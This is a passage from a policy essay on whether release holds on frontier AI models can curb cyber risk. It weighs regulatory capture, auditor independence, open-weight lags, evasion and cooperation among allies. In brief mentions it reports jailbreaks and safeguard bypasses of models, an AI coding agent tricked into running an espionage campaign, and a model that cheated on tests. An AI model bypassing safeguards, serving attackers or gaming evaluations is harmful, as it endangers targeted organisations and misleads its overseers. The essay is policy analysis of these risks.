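- an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
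- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Trump's June order cut the review period to 30 days, from a reported maximum of 90 in the May draft. This change comes fairly close to meeting this test. Industry had asked for 14 days, and a critic can argue that the cut hurt the public by leaving less time for repairs. But nobody has shown that lobbying caused the cut, and an official could have chosen 30 days because testers need no more.

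If this was capture, it weakened a rule, whereas the airlines in Stigler's example benefited from a strong rule that kept competitors out. Release-timing rules are vulnerable to both kinds of capture.

### Rules that rivals cannot afford

If a review costs a developer $10 million in staff and computing, that is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. The economist Sam Peltzman finds this heavier burden on smaller companies even in rules that may be worth having, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell.

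A hold gives incumbents another advantage. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during the hold, but a newcomer waiting to launch its first model has nothing to sell.

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all asked for some form of oversight, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Under his proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and formal rules could follow once the tests had been shown to work (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis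 Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that by late September the three companies were planning such a body without government oversight. A Chinese account by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the body would set the criteria for which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round. This would save them money at first but could leave them with little say in standards that bind them later.

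Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Trump was suspicious of the developers for a different reason. On September 14 he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Stigler's theory suggests that they call for rules they expect to hurt their rivals more. Trump has a point, since a rule that would ruin OpenAI can't be a scheme to enrich it, but a 30-day wait is far less severe. A company that releases a model every eleven weeks could still do so, with each launch a month later.

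The specific rules that developers support are better evidence of their motives than their general support for regulation. If they backed rules that cost them money and spared smaller rivals, such as the FRONTIER Act's audits, which apply only to the largest developers, this first kind of capture would be a poor explanation for their support.

### Regulators who depend on the developers

Officials without their own experts and computers have to ask developers what a model can do. They can come to see its risks as the developers do, even if nobody bribes or threatens them. Carpenter and Moss would call this capture only if the industry brought it about deliberately, but the public could be just as badly protected either way.

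Hassabis's plan would create some of this dependence. According to SiliconANGLE, he expects industry to provide most of the money and wants private companies to supply most of the computing and technical talent. As a safeguard, he proposes a board of independent experts and open-source representatives.

However, independent experts are scarce. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers to the new standards body include Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. His overlapping roles are due more to the small size of the field than to anything particular to him.

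Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, because the developers they audit pay them. Sexton warns that this could turn IVOs into rubber stamps. Suppose a developer pays its auditor $20 million a year under a contract likely to last five years. A damning report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 25 percentage points would cost the auditor an average of $25 million in revenue. Only a handful of developers would need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so replacing a lost client would be hard.

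A developer can also limit what auditors see. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November gives staff from four outside organisations much less access, according to researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

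OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The assessors still have more access than most outsiders have had, but an assessor who needs the company's permission to speak to employees will probably hear from fewer engineers who are worried.

Keeping developers at a distance has drawbacks too. Reiss (2014) argues that close ties can give an agency better information, increase compliance and prevent unintended consequences. A tester can work with a developer and still publish unflattering results, as AISI did for GPT-6 Astra. AISI is funded by the British government, which probably makes this easier. More reports of that kind would be evidence against the fear that testers who depend on developers will stay silent.

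### Reward and punishment

An official who can block a model's release can ask for something in return for approving it. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how one administration might ask for safeguards against hacking and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

Loesel's example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public generative AI in 2023. He says regulators then began withholding approval until models also fitted "core socialist values". Courts and free-speech law would make this harder in the United States, but a developer facing an expensive delay might give in before a court heard the case. The left-leaning Center for American Progress shares this worry and points to Trump's existing order against "woke AI".

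The main allegation of favouritism in 2026 is that officials treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI. Officials left GPT-5.5 alone. Sexton also points out that the officials who heard about Fable 5's jailbreak had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The Center for American Progress sees a motive in the Pentagon's legal and political fight with Anthropic, which had been going on since February, and in its wish to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

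Other facts fit the allegation less well. Officials also delayed GPT-5.6. They may not have known on June 12 that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Amazon, which found the jailbreak, is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to want Anthropic's models shut down. The think tank itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

Two companies are too few to establish a pattern of unequal treatment. The most useful evidence the government could provide is whether it tried the same technique on GPT-5.5. If it did and the safeguards withstood it, the charge of unequal treatment would be much weaker.

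Choosing the trusted partners is a less visible way to grant favours. A bank that gets access to a model a month early can repair its systems before its competitors do, and may find other profitable uses for the model. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the government secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, though outsiders would struggle to detect it under an unpublished framework.

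### Holds that serve somebody else

Companies that don't develop AI could also use a hold for their own ends. Stigler studied a similar case, the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had set by the early 1930s, partly to protect the roads. He found that the limits tended to be stricter where railways made shorter trips and therefore faced more competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Limits were also looser in states with better roads, so they probably served the public to some extent.

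A readiness condition would create similar opportunities. A software company losing customers to AI coding tools could argue that its sector needed another six months to prepare. A hospital association could lobby for a standard that its members were far from meeting, along with public money to help them meet it. No government has yet adopted such a condition. If one did, and sectors asked to be certified early, that would be evidence against this danger.

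The NSA already has a role in American reviews, and a hold would give it weeks of access to a model while its foreign targets could not use that model to find their own flaws. The agency also has a record of keeping flaws secret. For years it used an exploit for Microsoft Windows called EternalBlue, then lost control of it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but in May attackers used the exploit to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted hospitals across England. The NSA also runs the secretariat for the US government's process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret.

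There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept secret any flaw it learned of through the 2026 reviews. It would struggle to do so for long, because the developer has the same model and can report the same flaw. The best check would be a log of when the agency learned of each flaw and when it told the maintainer. Short gaps between those dates would be strong evidence against the suspicion that the agency withholds flaws, and someone outside the agency would need to explain any long gap.

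### Safeguards and secrecy

| Safeguard | What it limits best | Main weakness | Conflict with secret testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Unequal treatment | Developers can train models to pass | Serious if the tests are published too |
| Time limits | Holds prolonged by agencies or sectors | Rushed officials rely more on developers | Little |
| Judicial review | Political punishment | A short hold can end before a ruling | Evidence may be classified |
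| Size thresholds | Costs for small rivals | A small developer's dangerous model escapes | Little |
| Separate funding | Auditors' dependence on clients | Developers still control access | Little |
| Rotation of auditors | Cosy relationships | Each new auditor has to learn the systems | More people need clearances |
| Reporting to Congress | Secret favours and hidden flaws | Lawmakers have partisan motives too | Moderate, if committees hear it in private |

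The first safeguard conflicts most with cyber testing, because developers who knew the NSA's tests could train their models to fail them. The agency could still guard against the suspicion that it moved the threshold after seeing whose model was above it. Before testing begins, it could publish the general criteria and give the exact threshold to its inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general could then compare how the agency treated two developers without revealing the tests.

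Another essay in ProMarket supports a proposal to have inspectors general look for capture, on the grounds that courts are poorly suited to detecting it. But a court can strike down a decision that an agency can't explain, even without finding capture, and judges can read classified evidence in private. Judges also have more job security than inspectors general, about 17 of whom Trump dismissed in January 2025.

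Exempting developers below a certain size is the most direct way to protect small rivals. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies rather than setting rules for particular models, partly because criteria based on a model's features go out of date quickly. If a small company built a highly capable model, however, these rules would not cover its cyber risks. A government could partly fix this by testing every model above a capability threshold and paying for small developers' tests.

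An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence for separate funding. Factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the change in payment mattered on its own. AI developers could likewise pay into a fund that a regulator would use to hire and assign IVOs.

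Rotation would be harder with so few qualified auditors. American law requires accounting firms to change the partner leading a company's audit every five years but lets the firm stay. The same compromise would suit IVOs. Sexton points out that getting classified information is already more cumbersome for them than for a government agency.

Reports to Congress could list every hold on a model's release, its length and reason, and the partners who got early access. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites signs that mandatory incident reports to Congress might win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Those reports would cover developers' accidents, so lawmakers would have to extend them to the government's own decisions.

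### If developers keep the decision

A developer that sets its own release date already controls the decision, so it doesn't need to capture a regulator. The public then has even less say than it would under a regulator unduly influenced by industry.

Self-regulation would change this only if the new body could act against its founders. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and the government supervises it. The developers' proposed body would have no government supervision, and Stan reports that they had not specified its enforcement powers. The White House Accord has a similar gap. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

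Government supervision remains possible. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was involved in a proposal based on FINRA that the White House was reviewing in July. 李 reports that plans for a joint public-private body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed them. If so, industry pressure helped prevent the creation of a regulator. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October Clayton was still considering whether to let the industry set up its own body.

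Developers sometimes restrain themselves. When Anthropic announced its six-week training delay in November, it also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said its own pause in September had hurt its competitive position, and called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. But rivals that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, so even a well-meant agreement might need government approval.

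Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but leave the public better off than with none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement. Suppose the best delay for a model's release is 90 days. The developer would wait 14 days without regulation, and a regulator under industry pressure orders 30. The capture is weak because the public still gets 16 more days of repairs than it would without the regulator.

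Favouritism can do more damage than this kind of weakness. If the regulator cleared one developer's model immediately and held a rival's equally dangerous model for 180 days, the average hold would be 90 days, but attackers would have the first model on day one. The rival would lose half a year of sales for almost no gain in security.

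## Release abroad and open weights

A country can delay only the models its laws cover, but an exploit is just as useful to an attacker whichever country's model wrote it. A delay therefore loses most of its value once an equally capable model is released elsewhere.

### Ways round a national hold

The most obvious way is for a foreign developer to release an equally capable model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained partly on cyber tasks in controlled environments. No American hold could have covered the model. However, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai itself held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first.

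An American developer could also launch its model abroad first. If the law covered only customers in the United States, the developer could open its service in Canada on the first day, and a criminal there could use it to attack a hospital in Ohio. Congress could close this gap by forbidding American companies to release a covered model anywhere until the hold ends. It would also need to bar them from sending the weights to a foreign subsidiary. The Biden administration wrote an export rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 without a replacement (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

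Users can reach a foreign service over the internet even if its developer never launches it in their country. For example, in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used ordinary commercial accounts to trick Anthropic's coding agent into carrying out most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. An American criminal could probably open an account with a Chinese service just as easily.

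Finally, anyone who has a model's weights can publish them. An American hold could have stopped Amazon from publishing the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, but not the Chinese company Moonshot AI from publishing those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The White House's voluntary framework leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

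Open weights undermine a hold most, because a foreign company that runs its model on its own servers can still refuse requests and close accounts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and never got past those of the Claude models tested. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The exact percentage matters little, because anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

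### How far behind the open models are

The lag is the time between the release of a leading closed model and that of an open model that matches it. Estimates range from two to about eight months, depending on what testers measure.

The shortest estimates cover general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, and compares the difference in capability to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

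AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives the fullest estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks on skills such as reverse engineering and also tested them on its cyber ranges. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got as far on the 32-step range as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other Chinese model, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the range than a closed model released seven months before it. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

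AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Evidence on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has since partly resolved this question. The US government estimates that it trails leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimates a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Closed models had begun making similar progress about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

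Anthropic's comparison makes the lag look shorter. It used ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working exploits for a set of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If Z.ai published the weights at the end of August as planned, an open model nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on this test in about 20 weeks.

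But closed models had improved by then. In a July test that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the strongest closed models took full control in an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 tasks. GLM-5.3's success rate in Anthropic's test was equivalent to about five of 41 tasks. The two tests may have used different settings, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that matches Mythos Preview is far from matching the best model of the day, which is the one a hold would apply to.

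All these figures could be wrong in either direction. AISI didn't tune the open models for its tests, so they may be slightly more capable than the results suggest. But *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch AI's four-month gap nearly eight months. Irregular also found that code memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 flaw-finding runs it examined. The model may therefore do worse on software that wasn't in its training data, although closed models have the same weakness.

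Price matters too, because an attacker can make up for a weaker model by trying more often. The testing company Vals had AI models try to break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. DeepSeek fell further behind in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, meeting 21 of 31 objectives compared with 27 for OpenAI's model.

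### How long a hold protects

Suppose a government holds a model for H months, and an equal foreign model arrives L months after the day the developer would otherwise have released its own. Attackers go without the capability until the earlier of the two dates:

protection = min(H, L)

The table gives the months of protection for lags of two, four and seven months. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, and Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to two.

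| Length of hold | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 months | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 7 | 4 | 2 |

A one-month hold gives a full month of protection even with the shortest lag. With a four-month lag, extending a hold from three months to six adds only one month of protection, and extending it to twelve adds no more, so the public would wait a year for four months of protection. If the lag shrank to two months, even a three-month hold would give only two months of protection.

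For example, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match it between early January and early April 2027. A hold on Astra's release that began in September would probably no longer serve its purpose by May 2027.

The formula assumes that the foreign developer makes progress on its own. If it relies on distilling the American model, it can't start until it has access to that model. Protection then lasts for the shorter of H and I, where I is the time the developer would need without distillation. If I is nine months and L is four, a 12-month hold gives nine months of protection instead of four, and a six-month hold gives six instead of four. A three-month hold gives three months either way, so blocking distillation extends protection only when the hold is longer than the ordinary lag.

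It is unclear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation for their models' hacking ability. In April the White House claimed that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of GLM 5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, as a counterexample. Z.ai's practice environments for GLM-5.3 would work without any American model.

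Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, so it offers a rough test of whether withholding a model slows competitors. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 still nearly matched it on ExploitBench in about 20 weeks, close to the short end of the usual lag. Z.ai could have learned from other American models in the meantime, since GPT-5.5 was on sale to the public. Withholding one company's model therefore does little to block distillation while a rival's comparable model is available.

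### Does evasion make a hold useless?

Critics of holds can point to the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Engineers spread the knowledge anyway, through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models raise the same problem.

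The comparison shows that a government can't keep software from foreigners permanently. A hold aims only to keep a capability from attackers for a few months while defenders use it. It would be useless if an equal model were already available on the first day, or if nobody made repairs during the wait. Defenders get the full length of the hold if it ends before an equal model becomes available elsewhere.

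Defenders can patch many machines in that time. Under the assumptions of the earlier 500-flaw illustration, if repairs begin on the first day, the average flaw is patched on 56% of affected machines after three months, 73% after four and 94% after seven. With a lag of two months, the figure would be only 28%. The difference between the ends of AISI's range therefore matters about as much as any choice a legislator could make about the length of the hold.

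There is some evidence that defenders use a head start. Mediafax reproduces a post about a study of 13 large firms that got early access to Mythos Preview. These firms disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected, based on a comparison with 267 Chinese technology firms, which had no access. Compared with 26 large firms from other countries, the increase was about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and disclosing a flaw doesn't mean anyone has installed the fix.

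An open model can do damage well before it equals the withheld one, by exploiting flaws whose fixes have been published but not yet installed. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The period of protection may therefore be shorter than the table suggests.

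A law could limit the waste by ending a hold early when an equal model appears abroad. Officials would need to test foreign models quickly, as British and American testers did when they published a first assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after Moonshot AI released it and before its weights were due. The government should run the comparison itself, because the developer of the held model would have an incentive to exaggerate the foreign model's abilities.

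### Defenders in allied countries

A hold can also keep a model from defenders in friendly countries, who have no say in the decision. When the June export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and usually without contractual remedy. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. The first exemption went to organisations in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

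Attackers could still use open models, so an ally can end up without the best tools for defence and unprotected from attackers whose tools are almost as good.

A readiness condition could also leave other countries exposed if it covered only domestic operators. If the United States allowed a model's release once 95% of its own water utilities qualified, utilities in Portugal would face the same attackers the next day, although nobody had checked their defences. The regulator could require utilities in allied countries to qualify too, but then a slow operator in Portugal could delay a release in the United States.

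The better answer is to give allied defenders early access as part of a staged release. The European Commission's agreement on access to Mythos is a step in this direction. But Anthropic would still have to comply with any new licence requirement from Washington, despite the agreement. To be sure of access, an ally needs an exemption from the American government as well as a contract with the company.

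Even that might not be enough. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. The AI equivalent would be training frontier models at home, which Woodward and Rogoyski consider out of reach for nearly every country. They suggest that governments keep copies of open models and the computers to run them, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the best open models are mostly Chinese, and China could withhold future ones.

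Z.ai has used this opening to argue that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of leaving them to a few closed-model companies, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the June shutdown as an opportunity for Chinese rivals. If holds send foreign customers to those rivals, the revenue could pay for their next model. A hold that excludes allies could therefore shorten the lag it depends on.

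### Import restrictions

One response is to restrict foreign models at home, but an import restriction such as the China FIREWALL Act can bind only people and companies within reach of American law. A hospital's security team would obey the restriction and stop using GLM-5.3, but a ransomware gang in another country would keep using it, and a criminal in Ohio who already had the weights could run them without telling anyone.

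That would leave law-abiding defenders with fewer tools than their attackers. Hugging Face, for example, could have lost GLM-5.2, the open Chinese model it fell back on during the July attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued more generally in a letter that month that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' own, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A critic quoted by The Next Web answers that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. He is probably right about the hospital, but taking away its model wouldn't help it adapt faster.

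OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington at the time. Both companies have real security concerns, and they would also gain if American customers lost a cheap alternative to their models.

A letter for 179 founders and technology companies, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, proposed that government and critical infrastructure could face strict rules on models that a company in a hostile country develops or operates remotely, while Americans could still run published weights on their own machines. This would protect sensitive data from a foreign operator, but it would do almost nothing to extend a hold, because attackers would still have the weights.

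### Shared testing among allies

Allied governments could instead agree to accept one another's tests, an arrangement called mutual recognition. A developer would then submit a model once, and several countries could start and end their holds on the same day. This would stop a developer from launching first in the most lenient of them.

Cooperation has begun, though without any such agreement. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest frontier models. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute assessed GLM-5.3 separately, with CAISI publishing on September 17 and the Japanese institute on October 30. The Japanese testers found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超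 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A second test can catch mistakes in the first, but testers are scarce, and the weights had been public for about two months by the time the second assessment was published.

Countries that shared tests of a model could still differ in how ready they were for it. Britain, for example, could accept an American score for GPT-6 Astra even though its hospitals had installed fewer patches than American ones. The countries would have to choose between a common release date and separate national dates, and if the dates were separate, the earliest would set the effective limit. Shared testing could lengthen the lag only if China, or at least its leading developers, also took part.

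### Control through cloud providers

Governments could ask American and allied cloud companies not to host dangerous open models for unvetted customers. This could keep a model released abroad from many opportunistic attackers, because running a large model takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and few amateur criminals own that much equipment.

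States and well-funded gangs could buy their own chips or rent them elsewhere. The United States and China together control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so a large supply would fall outside an American rule. Cloud companies would also have to check what their customers run, and a security team testing its own network can look very much like an intruder.

Smaller models are a more serious gap. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version, public information about two known flaws, including one recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Kumari puts the cost at $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. An attacker could buy that much computing almost anywhere, and no cloud company would notice an order of that size.
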